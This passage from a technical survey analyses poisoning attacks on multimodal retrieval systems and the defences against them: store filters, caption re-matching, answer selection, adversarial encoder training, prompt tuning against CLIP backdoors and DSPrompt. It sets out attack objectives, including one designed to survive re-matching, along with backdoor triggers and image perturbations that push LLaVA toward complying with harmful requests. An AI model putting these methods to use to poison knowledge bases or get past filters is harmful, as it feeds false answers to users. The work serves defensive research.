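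M3Att did moderate damage overall, reducing performance by an average of 8.78% compared with a clean store across five models released by 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These systems read only the top entry, which was usually genuine, but the poison did more harm when it came first. On true-or-false questions about MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 73.2% with a clean store, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%. Under attack with CLIP as the retriever, it scored 63.5% overall and 50.0% on the questions for which the search returned a poisoned entry.

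### Seven filters on chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues tested M3Att against seven filters on IU-XRay, another collection of chest X-rays with reports, again with a CLIP retriever. Three of the filters screen the store before any search. Image clustering and text clustering remove very dense groups of similar items and isolated outliers, and a consistency check compares each image with its report.

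The other four filters act on retrieved entries. Perplexity filtering here tests the text of the entries and removes any that is not fluent. Anomaly detection removes entries that are unlike the others in the results. High-score truncation removes entries with unusually high similarity to the query, since poison aimed at one query often scores higher than any genuine entry. Low-score thresholding removes entries that are barely relevant. The table gives the share of queries with at least one poisoned entry in the results.

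| Filter | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Image clustering | 30.9% | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| Text clustering | 33.3% | 61.8% | 75.9% |
| Image-text consistency | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity | 30.7% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 29.6% | 62.4% | 74.1% |
| High-score truncation | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Low-score thresholding | 32.6% | 58.9% | 73.2% |

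The four filters on retrieved entries lower the top-5 rate by at most about 5 points. M3Att moves each picture towards the middle of a cluster, so the picture resembles its neighbours and is hard to detect as an anomaly. The picture's similarity to the query is high enough to pass the lower cut-off, but it is seldom extreme because the attacker did not optimise the picture for that query. High-score truncation nevertheless removed nearly a quarter of the cases in which poison ranked first.

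Some rates rise slightly under a filter, such as the top-3 rate, which goes from 60.7% to 62.8% with perplexity filtering. This can happen because discarding a genuine entry moves up the next one, which may be poisoned.

The consistency check cut the top-5 rate by 18 points, much more than the others did. Yang and colleagues write that the attack's success "remains largely unchanged" under the three filters that screen the store, which is true of the two clustering filters but not of the consistency check. The check probably works better because M3Att changes the report's findings and moves the image towards a generic target, so the report and image no longer match as closely as in the original entry.

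Yang and colleagues do not report how many genuine entries each filter discarded. A stricter consistency cut-off might have removed more of the poison, but the one used might already have discarded many genuine reports. The results cover only retrieval, so they do not show how many wrong diagnoses the filters would have prevented.

### Why a cut-off fitted to one attack misses another

An operator can set the false-alarm rate using only genuine entries, as Ha and colleagues did. But the detection rate depends on where the poisoned entries lie, which can't be determined from genuine entries.

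Suppose the image-caption similarities of genuine entries follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A filter that discards entries below 0.218 then removes 5% of the genuine ones. One attacker attaches false texts to unrelated pictures, and these entries have a mean similarity of 0.15. A second attacker generates pictures to fit the false texts, which raises the mean to 0.35. If both sets have the same standard deviation as the genuine entries, the filter catches 91% of the first attacker's entries and 0.4% of the second's. Catching half of the second attacker's entries would require a cut-off of 0.35, which would also discard 84% of the genuine entries.

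Cut-offs on retrieval scores have the same weakness. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, an upper limit of 0.90 would have removed most of the clean-label entries from *Poisoned-MRAG*, whose similarity to their queries averaged about 0.97. It would have removed almost none of the poisoned entries from the class version of PoisonedEye, whose similarity averaged 0.68, about the same as genuine entries. Any limit low enough to affect the class attack would also discard a large share of the genuine entries.

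Using several checks together covers more kinds of attack, but the false alarms accumulate. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of genuine entries together discard 9.75% of them, and with five entries retrieved, about 40% of clean queries lose at least one. To keep the combined rate at 5%, the operator has to make each check more lenient, and each then catches less poison. An attacker who knows a check can also optimise poisoned entries to pass it, as MM-MEPA does with image-caption similarity.

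Most of these checks also judge one entry at a time. *TraceGuard* (September 2026), which concerns poisoned training data, argues that judging each image-text pair alone misses poisons that act together. Similarly, five false entries about one building in a knowledge base may each look harmless, but together they fill the results and appear to confirm one another. Duplicate removal and clustering compare entries, but an attacker can avoid identical files and dense groups. M3Att spreads its 40 entries over 40 clusters, and image clustering lowered its top-5 rate by only 3 points.

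## Re-ranking and cross-checking what was retrieved

A filter either keeps an entry or discards it. Other query-time defences replace an entry's caption, compare the entry with the other results, or compare answers generated from different parts of the evidence. These methods use information from outside the entry, so they may catch a poisoned entry that looks normal by itself. They also add computation to each query, though the operator may be able to do some of it in advance.

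### RoCLIP as a training method

RoCLIP began as a defence against a different attack, which poisons an encoder's training data. The attacker adds mismatched picture-caption pairs, for example a picture of a deer with captions about trucks, so that the trained encoder places that picture among texts about trucks. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) prevent this by separating suspect pictures from their captions during training.

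The method keeps a pool of caption embeddings about 2% the size of the dataset and continually replaces the oldest with new ones. In every third pass through the data, it ignores each picture's own caption and uses the closest one in the pool. With z_j for the embedding of picture j and P for the pool, the substitute caption is

$$c_j=\arg\min_{p\in P}\lVert z_j-p\rVert .$$

The training loss for a batch of N pictures is then the usual CLIP loss with the substitutes in place of the original captions:

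$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle z_j,c_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle z_j,c_k\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle z_j,c_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle z_k,c_j\rangle/\tau}}\right].$$

The temperature τ, which the model learns during training, controls how strongly the loss penalises wrong captions that are close to a picture. Minimising the loss moves each picture towards its substitute caption and away from those of the other pictures.

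This works because the encoder learns common associations first. Many genuine pairs move pictures of deer towards captions about deer, while only a few poisoned pairs move one picture of a deer towards captions about trucks. Early in training, the caption closest to the poisoned picture is therefore unlikely to mention a truck. In the remaining passes, the method trains on the original pairs but crops or recolours the pictures and changes words in the captions.

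Yang and colleagues trained small CLIP models on a million image-text pairs and tried to make them mislabel 16 pictures. After ordinary training, the models gave 15 of the pictures the attacker's label. Training with RoCLIP reduced this to two. In a second attack, a small patch on a picture triggered the false label, and RoCLIP cut that attack's success rate from 78% to 0%.

The method's zero-shot accuracy was lower than CLIP's on seven of ten datasets, including ImageNet, where it fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, though Yang and colleagues describe the two as on a par. This matters for retrieval because a zero-shot test picks the label whose text is closest to the image, and a retriever compares images and texts in the same way.

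### Re-matching captions at query time

Most operators don't train their own encoders, but they can still apply the substitution to retrieved entries. Liu and colleagues use it this way to re-rank results with a frozen retriever. Their system compares each retrieved image with a set of texts and pairs it with the closest one, regardless of the image's stored caption.

A poisoned entry might pair an image resembling photographs of churches with text instructing the generator to answer "I don't know". Almost any genuine caption about a church is closer to that image than the refusal is. Re-matching therefore separates the image from the malicious text, and the image alone is harmless if the generator receives only captions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, RoCLIP-style re-ranking cut the success rate of PoisonedEye's class attack on Places365 from 81% to 26%, but the system took about three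 times as long to run as an undefended one.

However, RoCLIP relies on the encoder placing the deer near other deer, and it was built for training-time attacks that do not optimise the picture's pixels against the finished encoder. Attackers who poison a knowledge base often do optimise the pixels this way. The perturbation can then influence which text is closest to the picture's embedding, so the defence depends on an embedding that the attacker partly controls.

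Re-matching can also damage genuine entries. In training, a caption from the right category is enough, because the encoder only has to learn what a category such as deer looks like. But answering a question about who founded a castle requires the caption for that castle. If the encoder scores another castle's caption as slightly closer to the picture, re-matching gives the generator accurate information about the wrong castle.

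### An attack prepared for re-matching

An attacker who expects re-matching can try to keep the poisoned image similar to its own text. One way is to add a second term to the objective of a class attack such as that of Zhang and colleagues. With c for the centre of the class, T for the malicious text, and f_I and f_T for the image and text encoders, the combined objective is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(c,\Phi(I_0+\delta,T)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(I_0+\delta),f_T(T)\big).$$

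The first term makes the entry retrievable, the second helps it keep its text, and the weight β balances the two. To survive re-matching, the malicious text must be closer to the perturbed image than any other text in the comparison set is.

The two aims conflict less than one might expect. Suppose the retriever uses only the image, the attacker can move the image's embedding anywhere, and the malicious text has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the class centre. The best image vector then points along c + βt, where c is the class centre and t is the text's vector.

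| Weight β | Similarity of image to class centre | Similarity of image to malicious text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.974 | 0.417 |
| 0.5 | 0.914 | 0.581 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

If the best genuine caption scores 0.35 with the image, a weight of 0.25 is enough to keep the malicious text attached to the image. This weight reduces similarity to the centre by less than 3%, because cosine changes slowly when two vectors are nearly aligned.

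A real attacker is more constrained. The pixel budget limits how far the embedding can move, and when the lead over genuine entries is as small as the 0.01 on Places365, even a slight loss of similarity could make a poisoned entry lose its place. A larger comparison set also makes the attack harder because it is more likely to contain a caption that fits the image very well.

Some poisoned entries can survive re-matching without an extra term. In the localised attack of MM-PoisonRAG, for example, the attacker generates a picture to fit a false caption. That caption may already be the text closest to the picture, in which case re-matching returns the false caption.

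### Comparing several references

A system can also check whether the retrieved entries agree. IRAG, which Luo and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, combines image-text matching with a step called hazard separation. According to Liu and colleagues, it works over several references and depends on their containing overlapping information about the same query.

Any defence that relies on agreement needs most of the retrieved entries to be genuine. Suppose a system retrieves five entries, derives an answer from each and takes the majority. One poisoned entry cannot change the result if the four genuine ones agree, but three can. The attacks that add five pairs for one question can fill all five places, making the false answer unanimous.

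A defence based on redundancy also needs genuine entries that contain the answer. In the earlier example of the singer's earrings, only the attacker's caption mentions earrings, so comparing the captions would reveal no contradiction. This kind of defence is therefore least effective for obscure questions.

### Choosing between answers

The system can instead write several answers from different evidence and choose one. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) generates three answers to each question. The first uses only what the model learned in training, the second adds the retrieved texts, and the third adds the texts and an image. A selection step then decides which answer the user sees.

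Their main method, Field-Selector, gives a language model the question, the three answers, the retrieved texts and the image's metadata. The model rates the reliability of the texts and proposes an answer. A fixed rule then applies:

- If the rating is "conflicting", "suspicious" or "weak", the system returns the answer written without retrieval.
- Otherwise, it returns the text-only or the text-and-image answer if the model proposed one of them.
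- For any other proposal, including a malformed one, it again returns the answer written without retrieval.

Eletter and colleagues call this approach source-aware, where the "sources" are the model's own knowledge, the texts and the image. It needs no list of trustworthy websites and no record of who contributed an entry. The selecting model receives titles and web addresses, so it may recognise a dubious site. But a false Wikipedia edit has the same domain as a genuine article, and an attacker who writes an entry can often choose its title.

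The model that rates the evidence does not receive the image's pixels. If an edited photograph has an accurate title and caption, as in Vis-Poison, the only sign of the edit may be that the text-only answer differs from the one that used the image. If the texts do not mention the edited detail, the answers could just as well differ because the image was useful.

### How well the selection worked

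Eletter and colleagues tested the method on 110 factual questions that need answers several sentences long. They combined genuine or falsified texts with a genuine image or one of seven kinds of misleading image, which gave 16 versions of each question. GPT-4o mini scored every answer against genuine evidence, from 0 for unsupported to 1 for fully supported. The table gives average scores when the same model was both generator and selector.

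| Method | Genuine texts | Falsified texts |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Texts only | 0.920 | 0.430 |
| Texts and image | 0.908 | 0.490 |
| Answer most similar to the other two | 0.908 | 0.481 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 |

Choosing the answer most similar to the other two gave no protection. Two of the three answers draw on the same falsified texts, so they tend to resemble each other, and one of them is usually chosen over the answer from the model's own knowledge.

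Field-Selector did much better, mainly because it returned the answer written without retrieval in 98.9% of cases with falsified texts. Its score there is therefore close to the no-retrieval score. This fallback suits questions that the model can already answer reasonably well, but it would help little with recent events or obscure subjects, which are common reasons for using retrieval. It would rarely be correct on a question set like that of MM-PoisonRAG, which excludes questions the models can answer without retrieval.

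The method also raised many false alarms. With genuine texts, Field-Selector chose the text-only answer in 74.9% of cases. If it had used the no-retrieval answer in all the others, and the questions were equally hard, its expected score would be

$$0.749\times0.920+0.251\times0.768=0.882,$$

almost exactly the 0.881 it obtained. It therefore probably rejected about a quarter of the genuine evidence. By the same rough estimate, TextTrust, a simpler version that rates only the texts, rejected more than half.

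Averaged over genuine and falsified texts, TextTrust scored nearly as well as Field-Selector (0.800 against 0.816), and the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so most of the benefit comes from rating the texts. When the texts were genuine, misleading images changed the scores by at most 2.6 points on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about defending systems whose answers depend on images.

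The selecting model must be able to judge evidence. Eletter and colleagues repeated the test with three other models from 2024 and 2025, using each as both generator and selector. Each cell gives the score with genuine texts, then the score with falsified ones.

| Model | Texts and image | Field-Selector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.908 / 0.490 | 0.881 / 0.751 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.880 / 0.504 | 0.861 / 0.709 |
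| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.845 / 0.287 | 0.611 / 0.607 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.633 / 0.376 | 0.748 / 0.255 |

With Qwen, the nearly equal scores suggest that the system relied on the model's own knowledge almost regardless of the evidence. With Llama, the selection made the system more vulnerable to falsified texts. An operator who wants this defence may therefore need a stronger model for selection than for writing the answers.

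The falsified texts were also easier to detect than an adaptive attacker's would be, because Eletter and colleagues produced them by rewriting facts, without optimising them to pass the reliability rating. The selector may also have recognised some falsehoods because it already knew the correct answers, an advantage it would not have on questions outside its knowledge.

Rejecting bad evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one case, Field-Selector rejected a misleading image about William Post but returned an answer with wrong biographical details. The automatic judge still gave that answer full marks.

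### What can run before the query

Field-Selector needs three more model calls per question than a system that writes one answer. The operator cannot make these calls in advance because they depend on the question. Many other checks could run before a question arrives, although researchers usually test them during a query.

| Check | What it needs | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Image-caption consistency, perplexity of the text, forgery detection | The entry | Once, when someone adds the entry |
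| Duplicate removal, clustering, re-matching with a fixed pool of captions | The entry and the store or pool | At entry, with updates when the store or pool changes |
| Hub detection | The store and a sample of queries | At intervals |
| "Yes" reranker, high-score truncation | The entry and the query | At every query |
| Anomaly detection among results, comparison of references, Field-Selector | The query and the entries retrieved for it | At every query |

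When a check needs only the entry, the time at which it runs affects the amount of computation but not the accuracy. Checking a whole store of N entries takes N operations, while checking the k results of each query takes k operations per query, so the totals are equal after N/k queries. For the InfoSeek store of 481,782 entries and five results per query, that is about 96,000 queries. An operator can also check each entry the first time a search returns it and save the result, which takes at most N operations and skips entries that no search returns.

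The growing computation that Liu and colleagues criticise comes from the number of queries and the size of the store. Any check that has to run at every query takes more computation as queries increase, but the effect of the store's size depends on the design. Comparing five retrieved entries with one another takes ten pairwise comparisons, regardless of the store's size. Re-matching each image with all the captions in the store does take more computation as the store grows, but the result does not depend on the query, so the operator can compute it beforehand. When someone adds a caption, the system only needs to test whether the new caption is closer to any stored image than that image's current match. If each image is compared only with the captions retrieved for the query, re-matching has to wait for the search.

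Early checks have a drawback if the site immediately tells contributors that it has rejected an entry, because an attacker can revise and resubmit the entry until it passes. Delayed or unexplained rejections would reveal less to attackers, but they would also frustrate honest contributors.

Some of the comparison between entries can also happen before any query, when entries are added. Entries that a search returns together often lie close to one another in the embedding space, so a language model could compare each new entry with its nearest neighbours and flag contradictions, such as a caption that names a different founder for a castle. The model could not tell from the contradiction alone which founder was right, and a correction of an old error would trigger the same warning.

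## Training encoders and generators to resist bad evidence

Unlike query-time checks, training changes the models themselves. It can change the encoder by adjusting all its weights or adding a few trained vectors. It can also train the generator to assess the reliability of retrieved evidence. Researchers developed most of these methods for other problems, such as misclassified pictures, hidden triggers or blurred scans, so their value against a poisoned knowledge base is partly inferred.

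### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

In adversarial training, a program uses PGD to find the perturbation of each training picture that most disrupts the current model. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the disruption, and repeats both steps as the model changes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, apply this to CLIP's image encoder with a method called FARE:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

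Here x_i is a training picture, z is a perturbed version of it, φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the copy being trained. The attacker chooses z to maximise the loss, and the defender trains φ to minimise that maximum. Because the target is the original encoder's embedding of x_i, training needs no labels, and components built for the original encoder still work with the new one.

TeCoA, an earlier method published by Mao and colleagues in 2023, has the same min-max structure but trains the encoder to match each perturbed picture with its correct ImageNet class name. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's larger loss of accuracy on other datasets to this fixed set of class names.

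FARE's objective suits retrieval because limiting how far a perturbation can move a picture's embedding also limits the attacker's gain on every question, including unanticipated ones. If all vectors have length 1 and the embedding moves by at most a distance r, the picture's cosine similarity with any query changes by at most r. Training reduces r in practice but doesn't guarantee a limit on it.

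The table shows classification accuracy averaged over 13 datasets that were not used in training. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the original CLIP.

| Encoder | ε in training | Clean pictures | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
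| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Training against larger perturbations generally makes an encoder more robust to strong attacks but less accurate on clean pictures, though the effect varies by dataset. With FARE at 4/255, clean accuracy rose slightly on the everyday objects of Caltech101, from 83.3% to 84.7%, but fell from 79.2% to 58.1% on flower species and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. A retriever that has to tell one castle from another could perform worse if its encoder loses fine distinctions.

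In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training on class names departs too far from how CLIP originally learned. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses CLIP's contrastive loss on a million captioned pictures from the web, with perturbations that push pictures away from their captions. On a smaller CLIP model, its best version reached 55.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 38.4% under attacks at 1/255, the size used in training. TeCoA reached 51.4% and 33.0%, and the original CLIP reached 62.0% and 2.4%. Under attacks at 4/255, AdvFLYP's accuracy was 5.9%.

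Attacks on knowledge bases often allow changes of 16/255, well above those in these tests. For some tasks, resistance may extend to changes this large. Schlarmann and colleagues used pictures perturbed by up to 16/255 to try to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original CLIP as the image encoder, the perturbation raised the number of requests LLaVA complied with from 12 to 24 out of 40. With FARE as the encoder, the number rose only from 13 to 15. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

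An encoder's measured robustness also depends on the attack used to test it. In a comparison by Xing and colleagues, the TGA-ZSR method kept 37.9% accuracy under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. A good score against one attack is therefore weak evidence that an encoder would resist attackers who adapt to it.

A brief literature search found no test of an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder on a poisoned knowledge base. Such an encoder would have to remove about nine tenths of the similarity that the perturbation added to push a typical poisoned entry in Liu and colleagues' clean-label experiment back below the genuine entries in their example.

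In a fused retriever, the attacker can also manipulate the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies adversarial fine-tuning to CLIP's text encoder and reports better text-to-image retrieval under attack. It does not test RAG or perturbations optimised jointly in image and text. Neither kind of robust encoder would stop entries that are relevant but false, such as those of Liang and colleagues.

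Developers can train a retriever to rank false but relevant text lower by including examples of it in the training data. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, calls this hard negative training, because the model learns to separate relevant documents from plausible but misleading ones. *RAGuard* (2026) trains a text-only retriever this way. Each training example contains a question, a genuine passage and a poisoned one, and the loss falls to zero once the genuine passage is closer to the question than the poisoned one by a set margin. However, the retriever may partly memorise which passages are right for its training questions, and *RAGuard* does not claim that the defence works beyond the data it was tested on.

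### Training for blur and shadow

Ordinary damage to pictures also disrupts retrieval. *RobustVisRAG* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems that search images of document pages, some of them blurred, dark or torn. It adds a token to the image encoder to gather information about the damage. Information can flow from the image to this token but not back. One training objective gives pages with the same kind of damage similar vectors for this token. Another moves the rest of a damaged page's representation towards the clean page's and makes it independent of the damage token. After training, the system drops the token, so searches take no extra computation.

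The training data contain about 362,000 question-page pairs with 12 kinds of synthetic damage. For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues printed pages and photographed them under poor conditions. They also trained a version of the retriever with FARE. The table shows mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right page's rank, counting only the top ten) as a percentage.

| Retriever | Clean pages | Synthetic damage | Photographed damage |
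|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6 | 66.0 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4 | 68.7 | 58.3 |
| Fine-tuning with FARE | 78.4 | 69.1 | 59.4 |
| RobustVisRAG | 80.1 | 73.2 | 63.8 |

For the whole system, the share of correct answers on photographed pages rose from 43.0% to 55.4%.

On photographed pages, FARE scored only about one point higher than ordinary fine-tuning, so resistance to optimised perturbations helps little against natural damage. Resistance to natural damage probably helps little against optimised perturbations either, because random noise moves an embedding much less than an optimised perturbation of the same size, but Chen and colleagues did not test their system against an attacker. In their results, FARE was no less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on clean pages, so the losses seen in the classification tests may be smaller in a retriever that also trains on its own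 task.

### Soft prompts and visual prompts

Fine-tuning a whole encoder takes a lot of computation and can damage what it has learned. A soft prompt leaves the existing weights frozen and adds a few trained vectors to the input.

This works because of how a transformer, the type of network used in most current language models and many image encoders, processes its input. It converts the input into a sequence of vectors called tokens, which represent words or parts of words in text and square patches in an image. CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 tokens and adds a class token, whose final vector becomes the picture's embedding. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. An extra token therefore influences all the rest, even though the model's trained weights stay the same.

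A written prompt also influences a model through extra tokens, but each of its tokens must correspond to a piece of text. The vectors of a soft prompt can take any values, and training finds useful ones by gradient descent. Visual prompt tuning, which Jia and colleagues described in 2022, applies the idea to image encoders. In the deep version, several layers receive their own trained vectors. With c for the class token, e for the image tokens, p for the prompt vectors and V_d for frozen layer d,

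$$[c^{d+1},\,e^{d+1},\,\_\,]=V_d\big([c^d,\,e^d,\,p^d]\big).$$

The blank stands for the outputs at the prompt's positions, which the method discards and replaces with the next layer's prompt.

### Repulsive prompts against a backdoor

*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tunes visual prompts to repair a CLIP encoder with a backdoor. A backdoor comes from poisoned training data and sits in the model's weights, not in the knowledge base. It makes the model misbehave when a picture contains a trigger.

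To create the backdoor, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 captioned pictures, including 1,500 with a trigger and a caption for the attacker's chosen class, banana. The encoder then labelled almost any picture with the trigger as a banana. Their defence uses 50 prompt vectors of 768 numbers in each of nine layers, or 345,600 numbers in total, which is 0.27% of CLIP's parameters by their count. It trains them on 16 clean pictures per class with the loss

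$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\alpha}{L-D}\sum_{d=D+1}^{L}\cos\big(c^d,\sigma^d\big).$$

The first term rewards correct classification, which preserves what the encoder needs to recognise the classes. The second lowers the similarity between the class token c and its counterpart σ in the original encoder, from layer D + 1 to the last layer, L. This pushes the encoder away from everything it used to represent. The response to the trigger does not help with clean pictures, so it tends to disappear.

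Visual prompt tuning with the repulsion term cut the success rate of an attack called BadCLIP on ImageNet to 2.76%. The rate was 99.83% with no defence, 89.70% with an earlier defence called CleanCLIP, and 96.66% with ordinary visual prompt tuning, so the benefit comes from the repulsion term. Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures stayed at about 62%.

Accuracy fell more on images outside the training distribution, dropping from about 31% to 17% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. A prompt that keeps only the information that distinguishes 1,000 classes may discard details that a retriever needs.

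Zhang and colleagues also ran a retrieval test that resembles knowledge-base poisoning. They added one picture with the trigger to a collection, then searched the collection with captions of the target class. The picture reached the top ten results for 74.67% of these captions without a defence and for none with repulsive prompts. With the defence, the share of captions whose top result was their own picture fell from 73.24% to 69.89%. But this attack works only because the encoder has already learned the trigger.

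Under PGD perturbations of up to 8/255, the defence did not improve accuracy, which was 4.37% without it and 4.10% with it. Adversarial prompt tuning, which trains prompts on perturbed images, reached 13.97%. Frozen models with soft prompts can therefore gain some resistance to perturbations if the training includes them, as it does in DSPrompt.

### A generator that judges its evidence

Training the generator can address the generation condition of an attack. *VaccineRAG* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trains vision-language models to assess every retrieved item before answering.

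The dataset contains about 10,000 examples built from WebQA, each with an average of five retrieved items, about two of them helpful. GPT-4o described every item, explained why it was helpful or not, and wrote a conclusion based on the helpful ones. People checked the cases where GPT-4o's judgement differed from WebQA's label.

Training begins with ordinary supervised learning on 15% of the data, which teaches the format. The second stage adapts GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Standard GRPO gives each response one overall score, so good judgements followed by a poor conclusion receive the same signal as the conclusion. Partial-GRPO scores the parts separately. With n retrieved items, H_j for the model's judgement of item j, H*_j for the correct label and C_j for whether the conclusion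 cites it, the two main rewards are

$$r^h=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbf 1[H_j=H_j^*],\qquad r^c=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbf 1[C_j=H_j].$$

The first reward applies to the model's judgements and the second to its conclusion, which should cite exactly the items the model labelled helpful. A third reward checks the format. None of these rewards directly scores the final answer.

Sun and colleagues tested three open models from 2024 and 2025 on 858 questions. They gave each model the helpful items, then added as many as five unhelpful ones. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the scores were converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

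| Model | Untrained, none added | Untrained, five added | Trained, none added | Trained, five added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.8 | 37.3 | 58.9 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4 | 51.8 | 66.3 | 63.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.3 | 55.0 | 64.2 | 60.4 |

Training cut the loss from 7–11 points to 3–4. With a real retriever, the effect of training depended on how many items were retrieved. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 40.0 to 47.2 with 15 items, but lowered it from 37.6 to 33.9 with two.

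The "harmful" items in these tests are references that WebQA labels unhelpful. For example, one question compares the number of strings on an Irish bouzouki and an Estonian kannel, and one of its unhelpful items is a picture of a violin. Sun and colleagues do not describe any false captions written to mislead or images optimised for retrieval.

This training might still help against an entry whose text is only a refusal, since a refusal does not answer the question. A specific falsehood is harder to resist because it can answer the question directly. For example, a caption that names the wrong founder of a castle looks helpful by the criterion the model has learned. Adding such captions to the training data would require labels for truth as well as relevance. Even then, the model would need other evidence or prior knowledge to recognise a new falsehood.

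## DSPrompt, a retriever defended by learned soft prompts

DSPrompt, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, combines adversarial training with soft prompts. It trains a retriever against freshly optimised poison, updating only a few prompt vectors inside a frozen encoder. After training, poisoned entries should rank too low to reach the generator, so the system needs no separate check at query time.

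### Real and forged similarity

Liu and colleagues start from the idea that genuine and poisoned entries score well for different reasons. A genuine entry lies close to the query because its content is relevant. An attacker can bring a poisoned entry just as close, even if its picture has little to do with the query, by exploiting the encoder's oversensitivity to certain small pixel changes. If training reduces that sensitivity, the poisoned entry should become less similar to the query while the genuine entry stays close.

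The linear approximation used earlier to explain PGD shows what the defender has to reduce. With s for the similarity between query and entry, I₀ for the original picture, T for the text and xᵢ for the pixel values, the highest similarity an attacker can reach is about

$$s(q,I_0,T)+\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

The attacker chooses ε, the largest change per pixel value, so the defender has to make the slopes smaller. They are already tiny. PGD's gain of 0.19 in the clean-label test, spread over all the values of a 224 by 224 picture, corresponds to an average slope of about 0.00002.

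The argument applies only to the part of the score that comes from the perturbation. In a fused retriever, a poisoned text that repeats the user's question also adds similarity, regardless of the pixels. Suppose the query has a cosine of 0.55 with the text and 0.30 with the original picture, and the perturbation raises the picture's cosine to 0.60. If the picture and text have a cosine of 0.25 with each other both before and after the perturbation, the entry's fused similarity to the query rises from 0.54 to 0.73. A defence that cancelled the perturbation completely would bring it back to 0.54. The poisoned entry would then rank below a genuine entry that scores 0.67, but it would still rank first if the best genuine entry scored 0.50.

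Liu and colleagues also need the encoder to ignore adversarial pixel patterns without losing the fine visual details that distinguish one castle from another, a requirement they call selectivity. CLIP's loss of accuracy on flower species and satellite images after adversarial fine-tuning shows how hard this is. Their other two requirements are low compute, which is one reason for using soft prompts, and protection against attacks absent from training.

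Zhang and colleagues gave a similar reason for their repulsive prompts against backdoors. In their account, CLIP is vulnerable because it also encodes features that don't help predict the right class, which lets a trigger alter the embedding. Unlike their method, DSPrompt trains directly on poisoned entries.

### What happens inside a layer

DSPrompt adapts the deep version of visual prompt tuning. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) compared this with a shallow version that adds prompts only before the first layer. On five sets of pictures in fine-grained categories, such as bird species and car models, the deep version averaged 89.1% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the shallow one and 88.5% for retraining the whole network. These were classification tasks with labelled pictures, and the method also trained a new output layer, so the results do not show that prompts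 work equally well for retrieval.

In DSPrompt, both the image encoder and the text encoder receive prompts. Each layer works in three stages:

1. The program inserts the layer's prompt vectors directly after the start token.
2. The layer processes the longer sequence, and the original tokens take in information from the prompts through attention.
3. The program removes the prompts and passes the original tokens, now altered, to the next layer, which has prompts of its own.

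The prompts never accumulate, so the sequence always returns to its original length and the final embedding has the same size as before.

The effect on a token can be written exactly for one attention head, the unit that computes one weighted mixture of tokens. If the head gives a total weight of a to the prompts, its output for that token is

$$o'=(1-a)\,o+a\,u ,$$

where o is the output it would have produced without prompts and u is a weighted average of what the prompts contribute. The prompts therefore weaken the information that the token takes from the picture and add a learned correction. The weight a depends on the token, so a perturbed patch can receive a stronger correction than an ordinary one if training finds prompts that respond to the difference.

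A few prompts can have a large effect because attention weights grow exponentially with how well two tokens match. CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder turns a picture into 257 tokens. If an attention head weighted all tokens equally, four added prompts would receive 1.5% of the total weight (4 of 261). If each prompt's matching score were 3 points higher than that of the other tokens, each would receive about 20 times as much weight as an ordinary token, and the four together would receive 24%.

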